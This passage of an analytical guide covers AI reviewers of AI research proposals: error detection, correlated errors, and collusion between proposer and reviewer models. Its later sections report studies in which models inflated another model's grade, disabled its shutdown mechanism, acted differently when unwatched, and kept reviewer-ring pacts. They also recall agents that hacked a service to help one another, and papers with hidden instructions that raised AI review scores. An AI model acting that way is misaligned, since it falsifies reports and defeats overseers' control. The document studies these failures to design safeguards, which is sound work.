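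Suppose the training data comes from textbooks and internet forums. A reviewer might notice that forum posts have both more wrong labels and a higher loss than textbook passages. The rule would shift training towards textbooks, and that shift could raise a reasoning score even if the labels were irrelevant. The earlier tests don't exclude this explanation. Random weights remove the gain because they discount both sources equally, and correcting the labels removes it because corrected posts fall below the threshold and regain their full weight.

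A reviewer can sometimes refute an explanation with a fact that anyone can look up. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, included a figure that marked Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper. A reader objected that the model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December. The dates make memorisation very hard to defend, but they don't explain what produced the result.

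### Formats and rewards

There are four common formats, and each rewards something slightly different from finding the true cause.

| Format | How it works | What it rewards | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single critic | One person or model attacks the proposal | Finding a flaw | Inventing flaws, or stopping at an easy one |
| Panel | Several reviewers score the proposal separately, and someone combines the scores | Giving a plausible score | The average hides one good objection |
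| Debate | One model attacks the explanation, another defends it, and a judge decides | Persuading the judge | The better arguer wins with the worse case |
| Separate human team | Outsiders question the proposer and may run experiments | Reputation, or payment for confirmed flaws | Too little time, or reluctance to block a popular project |

A critic that earns credit only for flaws has a reason to report them in sound proposals. One remedy is to ask for a probability q that the rival explanation is right, and to charge the reviewer (q − y)² after an experiment has settled the question. Here y is 1 if the rival was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the reviewer's honest estimate is p, the expected charge is

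p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is smallest when q = p, so the reviewer does worse by exaggerating or holding back. The penalty applies only to objections that somebody tests, so a reviewer could still make untestable ones without being penalized.

### Reviewing the paper alone

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper has to trust its numbers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined how far this trust goes. GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics without running any experiments, inventing the data and drawing figures from it. Three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored each paper, and the researchers averaged their scores.

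The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. At the stricter one, the panel accepted roughly the same share of real papers as the conference did, about 32%. They estimated that a paper meeting the looser one had at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

| Tactic in the fabricated papers | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
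|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add polished ablations and precise statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The papers with fake ablations did well, but the study included no fabricated papers without any of the tactics, so it is unclear how much the ablations contributed. The result still gives an approver reason to treat a table of ablations in a proposal as an unverified claim until someone has seen the runs behind it.

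Reviewers also gave passing scores to papers they had flagged. o3 raised an integrity concern about 29.4% of the papers with fake ablations, but gave 52% of those it flagged an acceptance-level score. The other two models did this for a larger share of the papers they flagged, but they flagged so few that their percentages mean little. Because they flagged so few, adding them to o3 only raised the share of these papers with any concern from 29.4% to 31.8%, and their scores could outweigh o3's concerns.

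Requiring reviewers to check for fabrication had mixed results in a test on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers that deserved them. With the check, o3 caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. The other two models caught none of the fabricated papers.

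The four models involved all date from 2025. They also all came from OpenAI, so shared blind spots may have helped the fabrications get through. GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them, so a proposer that could revise and resubmit might do better. Jiang and colleagues recommend that no flagged paper should pass unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. For an approver, this means treating an integrity concern as a block on approval that a high score elsewhere can't offset.

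Scores from different models aren't interchangeable either. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 conference papers. Most models were too generous, especially to weaker papers. Llama-3.3-70B's ratings exceeded the human reviewers' by up to 2.4 points out of 10, while GPT-5.4 was harsher than the human reviewers at two of the three conferences. Instructions hidden in a paper could also raise its score.

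### Adding the logs and code

Some faults cannot be detected from the paper alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* describes a run in which Agent Laboratory, an automated research system, reported a test accuracy of 71%. The researchers had deliberately flipped 30% of the labels, so even a perfect method should have scored about 70%. The code from the run showed that the system had tested on only part of the data, which its paper did not mention.

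The researchers then measured how much logs and code help a reviewer. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 AI-run projects, half of which had the fault, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each project had it. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
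| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best of many results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The largest improvement was for test data used in training, which a reviewer can often see in the code. Finding selective reporting takes more work, because the reviewer has to compare the paper with every experiment in the logs.

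An accuracy of 74% is less useful than it sounds, because faults are usually rarer than in this test. With the full materials, the reviewer caught 78% of the faults but also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one proposal in ten has the fault, the chance that a flagged proposal really has it is

0.1 × 0.783 / (0.1 × 0.783 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 22%

With the paper alone, the same calculation gives about 10%, which is what the approver knew before the review.

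The test was also easier than ordinary reviewing in one respect, because the prompt named the fault and explained how to recognise it. When a fault was rare in the systems' own work, the researchers added it by hand. For example, they changed the code to put test data in a training set and edited the logs to match. A proposer that wanted to hide this fault would edit the logs so that they didn't match the code, so the reviewer needs logs that the proposer can't alter.

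### Working from a full record

How the record is organised also affects what a reviewer finds. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a research system that saves each query, result and version of the code in linked checkpoints. They took 50 claims from its work on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol then had to find the altered claims and cite evidence against them. Its score was

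F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged claims that were altered and R is the share of altered claims that it flagged. Over five different selections of altered claims, the auditor averaged 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so without the record the auditor probably found little to object to.

Auditors did less well with the records of two other systems, where the evidence was harder to find. Kosmos had data in a particular colour band for 44.3% of its stars, but the altered report gave the figure as 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the obvious summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In the record of an ordinary coding agent, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence for this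 was scattered across separate experiments.

The researchers also tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. Eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent to question. The first group reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The second group reported 33, 14 of which matched. With four people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The comparison also can't separate the agent's help from that of the checkpoints. Some of the unmatched reports may have been real errors that nobody had planted.

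An audit agent caught one fault that was certainly real. It traced some of DiscoveryAgent's stored predictions to a download of held-out test data, which DiscoveryAgent's instructions had forbidden. The researchers found the round in which this happened, restored the checkpoint before it and reran the later work with stricter controls.

Queen and colleagues caution that their scores measure how well auditors find errors in a record, not whether the science is correct. Each altered claim contradicted something the system had saved. If the weighting rule's reported scores match its logs, such an audit will find nothing wrong, even if the gain comes from the shift towards textbooks.

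### Reviewers that can calculate

Reviewers can also use tools to redo a calculation or look up a source. In the most detailed test of this, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. There were four types of error, each with subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error might change a second decimal place between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The researchers spread each paper's errors over three copies, with four in each, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms.

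The researchers tested twelve reviewers. Six were single models (three models with two prompts each), two used Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, three were publicly available review tools, and one was their own system, Skepthical. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of errors found in astrophysics papers, and the second is the percentage found in machine learning papers.

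| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 4.4 | 2.4 / 11.1 | 26.7 / 28.9 | 11.9 / 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 / 13.3 | 55.8 / 55.6 | 32.5 / 40.0 | 48.8 / 66.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 / 28.9 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
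| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7 / 60.0 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |

"General" covers errors such as a method that doesn't match the results, or an abstract that contradicts the body. With the same short prompt, the best and worst models differed by 49 percentage points in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning, so an approver learns very little from knowing only that "an AI reviewed it". The long prompt helped the weaker models most, raising Gemini to 37% and 51%. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors.

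Access to tools helped only when the reviewer used them. With the short prompt, Claude Code just read the astrophysics papers and replied, and it found 28.8% of the errors, fewer than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 programs and found 61.0%, but it never opened a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical has to fetch the cited papers, which probably explains its lead on astrophysics citations. It had no lead on citations in machine learning, where the models seem able to identify many false ones from memory. An approver who wants a reviewer to rerun a calculation should therefore make that step compulsory.

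Skepthical's overall advantage is less clear. It uses models from three developers and makes more calls than its competitors. GPT-5.5 with a shorter version of the long prompt scored within two points of it in both fields.

False alarms were fairly rare. For every reviewer except the two small models, less than 9% of objections to the clean astrophysics papers were clearly false. In machine learning, the rate for single models with the long prompt ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified the mathematical objections as false or not, which may have favoured Skepthical.

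Even the best reviewers missed between a fifth and a third of the planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, inadequate experiments and mistaken interpretations from the test, because such faults rarely have a clear right answer. An adversarial reviewer of a stated mechanism mostly has to find these kinds of faults.

### Judging research ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark meant to measure judgement by comparing models with experts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them. The benchmark has 92 pairs in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most of the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, were close to chance.

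Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark is too small to rank the models. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so their progress on other tasks had apparently not carried over to this one.

The human figure should also be interpreted carefully. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. According to the full paper by Baig and colleagues, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other pair only 53% of the time before the discussion. Keeping only judgements made with strong confidence after the discussion raised this to 68%, and requiring a clear gap between the two scores raised it further. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss anything. One of the researchers conceded that it would be fairer to conclude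 that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

Discussion alone did not help the researchers, so a debate format may not close the gap. Across all confidence levels, their agreement with the other pair fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. Among strongly confident judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only about 70 comparisons on each side, that could be chance. Perhaps discussion mainly helps people recognise which of their opinions to trust.

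The models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. An approver who uses a model to compare two explanations should at least present them in both orders.

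### Why contradictions are easier to find

Reviewers find contradictions much more reliably than they judge ideas. The percentages come from different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but a difference is to be expected. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing existing documents, while finding out whether wrong labels cause the gain may require a training run that nobody has done.

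*TASTE* is only indirect evidence for this, because choosing the better of two proposals is a different task from deciding whether an explanation is true. The experts whose preferences define the right answer may also be wrong. The gene-network study by Gogleva and colleagues is more relevant, because the models had trouble working out what each candidate cause predicted. It would therefore be useful to have an AI reviewer propose rival explanations, have a person check what each one predicts, and then run an experiment to decide between them.

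### Turning an objection into an ablation

The reviewer's objection about forum posts makes a prediction that can be tested without a training run. If forum posts make up 40% of both the data and the high-loss examples, the rule doesn't change the balance between the sources, and the objection fails. If forum posts make up 40% of the data but 80% of the high-loss examples, the objection is worth testing with an experiment.

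The experiment is a matched control. The experimenter discounts the same number of forum posts and textbook passages as the rule does, but chooses only examples with correct labels. The experimenter also adjusts the learning rate so that the training steps are the same size. This version shifts the data towards textbooks as much as the proposed rule does, but leaves the wrong labels at full weight.

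| | If wrong labels are the cause | If the shift to textbooks is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| **Proposed rule** | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| **New control** | 71.2 | 72.6 |

The baseline and the proposed rule already have ten runs each, so the only new runs needed are ten for the control. A cut-off halfway between the two predictions would again wrongly reject either explanation, if correct, about one time in forty. A score close to the cut-off would suggest that both causes contribute, and the approver could then request more seeds.

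A reviewer can produce objections much faster than anyone can test them. The approver can limit the reviewer to three experiments per proposal, so it has to choose the ones most likely to change the decision. Objections without a rival explanation or a possible experiment go back to the reviewer. The others stay open until there is a result, because proposers tend to answer criticism with caveats, as Kirgis and colleagues saw. Someone other than the proposer and the reviewer should run the experiments, since both now have a stake in the outcome.

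### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

An approver can test a reviewer by planting errors in proposals and counting how many it finds. The test also needs sound proposals, or a reviewer that objects to everything will get a perfect score. The reviewer should not know how many errors there are. A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty, since a reviewer that finds 16 of 20 planted errors may have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

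Planted errors can also give a rough idea of how many real ones remain. Software engineers call this error seeding. If a reviewer finds s of S planted errors and n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

n × S / s

If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones, there are probably about 8 real errors in total (6 × 20/15), so the reviewer missed about 2. This estimate assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may not resemble the mix that occurs naturally.

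The assumption is especially doubtful for stated mechanisms, because planted errors usually contradict something in the text or the record, while a false explanation may contradict nothing. The test should therefore include proposals in which every number is correct but the explanation is wrong. For example, an engineer could combine a new training method with a lower learning rate, confirm by ablation that the lower rate produces the whole gain, and write a proposal that credits the method. The reviewer passes if it identifies the learning rate as a possible cause and proposes an experiment that would reveal its effect. The test should include an equal number of proposals whose explanations are supported by ablations.

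Building such cases requires training runs, but a developer that routinely ablates proposals will already have some cases. It can give the reviewer an old proposal as it stood before the ablation and check whether the reviewer suggests the experiment that later refuted it. Well-known cases such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model are unsuitable because an AI reviewer's training data may include discussion of the ablations.

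## Shared errors and collusion between AI proposers and AI reviewers

Suppose an AI reviewer approves the weighting rule without mentioning that forum posts have both more wrong labels and a higher loss. It may share the proposer's blind spot, so neither noticed where the high-loss examples came from. It may have liked the explanation because the text resembles its own writing. Or it may have seen the problem and kept quiet so that the proposal would pass.

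The reviewer's approval looks the same to the approver in each case, but the remedies differ. To tell the cases apart, the approver can give the reviewer proposals with known faults, change one thing at a time, and see whether the reviewer approves fewer of them.

| What the approver changes | Shared blind spot | Preference for similar text | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person rewrites the proposal in another style and keeps the content | No change | Fewer approvals | No change |
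| The reviewer is told that a stranger wrote the proposal, not a related model | No change | Little change | Fewer approvals |
| The reviewer is told that rejection will not harm the proposer | No change | No change | Fewer approvals |

The second row is the least conclusive, because a familiar name could sway a reviewer that isn't trying to help. The method also fails if the reviewer recognises the test and behaves well during it.

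### The arithmetic of shared errors

Let p be the share of flaws that a reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if they miss flaws independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a given flaw is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of flaws will both miss 4% of them if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%.

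The formula also applies to a proposer and its reviewer, with worse consequences. A proposer that makes a sincere error has already missed the flaw. If the proposer and reviewer each miss 20% of flaws and their misses correlate at 0.5, the reviewer will miss 0.12 / 0.2 = 60% of the flaws that the proposer missed. An approver who had measured the reviewer on other people's errors would expect it to miss 20%.

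Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. Suppose that on half of all flaws every reviewer reacts in the same way, and that on the other half they err independently. The correlation is again 0.5, and the chance that all n reviewers miss a flaw is

ρp + (1 − ρ)pⁿ

| Reviewers | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
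| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The first term does not depend on n, so a hundred reviewers would still miss 10%. Jiang and colleagues' *BadScientist* gives an error bound for review panels that assumes independent reviewers, so it omits this floor.

Averaging scores has a similar limit. If each reviewer's score has an error with variance σ², the error of the average of n scores has variance

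σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

This never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, any number of reviewers is worth at most two independent ones.

### How similar the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong on the Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

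These percentages leave out how often two models fail on the same question, so they are not the correlation ρ. They still matter for review, because when the proposer and the reviewer make different mistakes, their disagreement may alert the approver, who would see only agreement if both made the same mistake.

Choosing a reviewer from a different company than the proposer may not reduce shared errors much. On Helm, the rate of identical mistakes was only 2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, but about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covers open models, the increases were about 7 points for a shared company, 8 for a shared base architecture, and 5 for the same rise in accuracy. Models from different companies can also have a connection that isn't public. One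 model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the probability expected for independent models with the same accuracies. Across 130 models, κ was higher among more capable ones, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

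They also had nine models judge whether other models' answers to exam questions were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

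Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but shared errors alone could produce it. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will accept that answer from any model. Kim and colleagues describe this effect in their data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked some correct answers as wrong. A reviewer weaker than the proposer could likewise reject a true explanation.

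The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work has found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, so correlated errors may not explain the whole gap. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, though with 15 models some of those answers were surely lucky guesses.

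A panel of reviewers should therefore not vote on objections. If only one reviewer in fifteen points out the shift from forum posts to textbooks, a vote would discard the objection even though an experiment could settle it.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* reported in 2024 that all 37 models tested had failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. On one question they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. Some of these questions may have a faulty answer key, but unanimous agreement among the models can't show whether the key or the models are wrong.

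Reviewers' misses overlap less when the errors are contradictions inside a paper. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones six reviewers or groups of reviewers found. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. On numerical errors, Skepthical missed 20% and Claude Code with the long prompt missed 9%. The correlation between them on these errors was only 0.04, so both would miss about 2%.

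These two reviewers both use Claude Opus 4.7, though Skepthical also uses models from other developers. Different checking procedures may therefore provide some of the independence that using models from different companies doesn't. But another AI model planted the errors in existing papers, so these errors are weak evidence about the mistakes a proposer makes in its own reasoning, which a related reviewer may be more likely to repeat.

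### Whether AI reviewers prefer AI writing

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, then scored both sets with a review system running on DeepSeek-R1. Among pairs matched by topic, the AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human one in 26%. Human reviewers did not share this preference. The researchers attribute the system's preference partly to style, since the AI papers were more concise and had a more varied vocabulary, and partly to its bias against critical statements about issues such as risk and fairness.

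The results could be a cause as well as the style. To save time, the AI authors predicted their experimental results instead of running the experiments, and predicted results may well be tidier than real ones. Rewriting the human papers in the AI style, with their results unchanged, would separate the two explanations. If reviewers dislike critical statements, an honest proposer that lists possible side effects could also score lower than one that leaves them out.

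*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts had AI assistance. In the ICLR data, AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looks like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

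AI-assisted reviews' apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when the researchers controlled for paper quality. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers regardless of who had written them, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. Reviews written entirely by AI gave such similar ratings that they barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. An approver should worry about leniency towards weak work even without favouritism, because it helps a faulty proposal just as much.

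Zubeldia and colleagues tested for favouritism between models of the same family. In their benchmark, three judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided whether each review had found a planted error. For each of the eight reviewers built on a single family, the researchers took the share of errors that the related judge credited and subtracted the average share that the other two credited:

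Δ = related judge's rate − average of the other two judges' rates

Favouritism would make Δ positive. Δ averaged −1.4 percentage points in astrophysics (95% interval −2.4 to −0.4) and −0.2 points in machine learning (−1.0 to 0.7). When the judges split two to one, the related judge was in the minority about a quarter of the time, and it showed no tendency to be the only judge crediting a find.

This is good evidence against favouritism in that task, but the task left little room for it. The judges had a list of the planted errors and only had to look for them in the review, and their votes correlated at 0.90 or more. When they had no list, like a reviewer of a stated mechanism, and had to decide whether an objection was valid, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58.

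The test also cannot detect a bias that all three judges share, because it compares the judges only with each other. A person who checked 132 of the panel's verdicts on one paper agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a find that the person rejected. Five cases are too few to establish that the judges are all too lenient.

### Models that protect other models

Cooperation is a different failure, in which the reviewer's report no longer matches its own assessment. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested for this. In some scenarios, a model had to grade another model's work, which was designed to fail, and the other model would be shut down if the grade was too low. Nobody asked the grader to protect it. All eight models tested sometimes acted to protect the other model, for instance by raising its grade or disabling the shutdown mechanism, and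 they did so more often when that model had been cooperative in the past.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that some models graded honestly when they believed people were watching and raised the grades when they believed no one was. A shared blind spot doesn't easily explain this difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical, which is much easier for an approver to deal with than a false grade.

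The most striking rates are for behaviour other than grading. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a cooperative model in 99.7% of trials, but an approver can't infer from this how often it would inflate a score. Potter's team does not know the cause, but possibilities include role-play, imitation of the training data and an overly broad idea of what counts as harm.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that protection tends to be stronger for cooperative peers, but the rates varied, with those for Gemini 3 Flash differing from the original by more than 20 percentage points. As a control, the replication also tested four models with the AI colleague replaced by a human employee who would lose their job. The models protected the person about as much as the AI.

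This is evidence against loyalty among AI systems as the explanation, and it is consistent with a general reluctance to cause harm. A reviewer may still hide a fault if it thinks reporting it will hurt someone. The remedy is simple in this case, because rejecting the weighting rule does not shut anything down and the approver has no reason to suggest otherwise to the reviewer.

### A ring of twenty reviewers

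Cooperation does the most damage when partners can arrange to review each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences in which some reviewers had formed a ring and gave each other's papers the top score. Let A be the number of reviewers in the pool, R the number who review each paper, and m the number of the author's allies. Under random assignment, the expected number of allies among a paper's reviewers is

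E = Rm / (A − 1)

and the chance of meeting at least one ally is at most E. With 10,000 reviewers, four per paper and a ring of 20, E is 4 × 19 / 9,999, or about 0.8%. A top score from an ally changed the decision about 31% of the time, since many papers would have been accepted or rejected anyway. In the simulation, the ring won 0.243% of its papers through collusion.

The result changed completely when reviewers could bid for papers. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability π, the chance of meeting at least one ally is at least

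1 − (1 − π)ᵐ

This chance does not depend on the size of the pool. If the conference grants 30% of allies' bids, a paper has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one ally as a reviewer, and many papers get several. At that rate, the ring won 71.0% of its papers through collusion. To keep the chance of getting an ally below 10%, the conference could grant no more than about 0.55% of allies' bids.

In a smaller version, language models from two families played the reviewers. Members of a ring gave allies the top score at least 83% of the times they could. They also marked down outsiders' papers more often than other reviewers did, and some of this difference remained when the researchers told them to count only their own acceptances. Because the researchers had set up the rings and explained the payoffs, the result shows that models will keep such a pact but doesn't show whether they would form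 one during ordinary review.

The numbers don't apply directly to a developer, who may have six models to choose from instead of 10,000 reviewers. If one model proposes the change and one of the other five is its ally, a developer who picks two of those five at random has a 40% chance of picking the ally. Running thousands of copies of each model doesn't enlarge the pool, because if one copy is an ally, the others probably are too.

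### Whether capable AI systems would collude

The main argument that an AI proposer and an AI reviewer would collude is that they may share goals. Suppose training has given a model an unwanted goal, and the same model or a closely related one reviews its proposals. If a proposal serves that goal, the reviewer has a reason to approve it. The two do not need to communicate, since each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself.

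Repeated dealings could produce collusion even between systems with different goals. Suppose that two models review each other's faulty proposals in every round. Each gains b when its own proposal passes and r when it reports a fault in the other's. If one reports, the other stops keeping quiet from then on. With a probability δ that the pair meets again after each round, keeping quiet pays if

δb ≥ r

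If b is 10 and r is 2, the reviewer gains at least as much from silence as from reporting whenever the chance of meeting the proposer again is at least 20%. The approver can make silence less attractive by raising the reward for reporting or by making another meeting less likely. Neither step is sure to work when the reviewer shares the proposer's goals, because a reviewer that values the proposal's success at more than r will stay silent even if the two never meet again.

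Eric Drexler has argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and the essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that developers can make collusion hard. Developers can choose systems with different training, knowledge and objectives, give them different tasks, and limit their communication and their memory of past interactions. If a deception depends on every system keeping it secret, any one of them can expose it, so each additional system makes it more fragile.

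The strength of this argument depends on the same correlation as before. If each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of reporting a fault and decides independently, none of them reports it about 3% of the time. If their decisions correlate at 0.5 in the way described earlier, none of them reports it about 27% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5⁵).

The evidence that models increasingly make the same mistakes counts only indirectly against Drexler's argument, because two models can share a mistaken belief about chemistry without sharing a goal. A better objection is that developers must choose to meet his conditions, and a developer under time pressure may use its best model for every role. Another is that a system may not end up pursuing the reward it was trained on, in which case r is smaller than the developer thinks.

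Someone defending Drexler could reply that an approver needs only one honest objection, as long as it leads to an experiment that people can check. The reply is strong for faults that an experiment can reveal. It is weaker when the approver has to take the objector's word, because a lone dissenter may look like a reviewer that is mistaken.

Existing experiments show that current models will sometimes falsify a grade to protect someone, and that they will honour an alliance described to them. We don't yet know how often they would pass a faulty training method to help its proposer when there is no staged threat or assigned ally.

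### Safeguards

No single safeguard deals with all three failures.

| Safeguard | Shared blind spots | Preference | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model families | Some help | Some help | Some help |
| Hidden authorship | No help | Helps if it also hides the style | Some help |
| Random assignment | No help | No help | Strong in a large pool |
| No shared channel or memory | No help | No help | Some help |
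| Planted flaws | Measure it | Measure it | Measure it unless the reviewer recognises them |
| Rewards for confirmed faults | Little help | Some help | Helps if the reviewer values the reward |
| Human spot checks | Help where people see more | Help | Help |
| Experiments run by someone else | Help once someone asks the question | Help | Help |

When choosing among model families, the approver should measure how much their misses overlap, using old proposals whose flaws were discovered later. A somewhat weaker reviewer can be the better choice if its misses overlap less with the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws, adding a second that misses 25% independently leaves 5% undetected, while adding one that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' misses, leaves 12%. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends excluding the vote of any evaluator that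 shares lineage with the system it judges, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias across families.

Hiding the proposer's identity from the reviewer takes almost no effort. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 AI agents grade each other's answers and found that showing who wrote an answer affected the scores. A reviewer may still recognize the proposer's style after the name is removed, so the proposal should also follow a fixed form, such as the table of component, intermediate quantity, effect and refuting result.

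The reviewer should receive only the proposal, code and logs, with no memory of earlier reviews and no way to exchange messages with the proposer. This isolation can fail if the agents have wide access to a company's systems. *Peer preservation in LLMs* recalls an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents built themselves a message board, hacked Hugging Face and took unauthorised actions to help one another. Separating the two models can limit communication but not eliminate it, because the proposal itself still passes from one to the other.

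To test whether a reviewer treats related proposers differently, the approver can plant the same kinds of flaws in proposals labelled as coming from a related model and from an unrelated one, then compare the miss rates. By the same calculation as for refusal tests, distinguishing a 20% miss rate from a 30% one takes about 290 flaws under each label. A developer might accumulate that many over months of routine review, but not for a single proposal. If people write all the flaws, the detection rate will be weak evidence of how well the reviewer catches mistakes it shares with the proposer.

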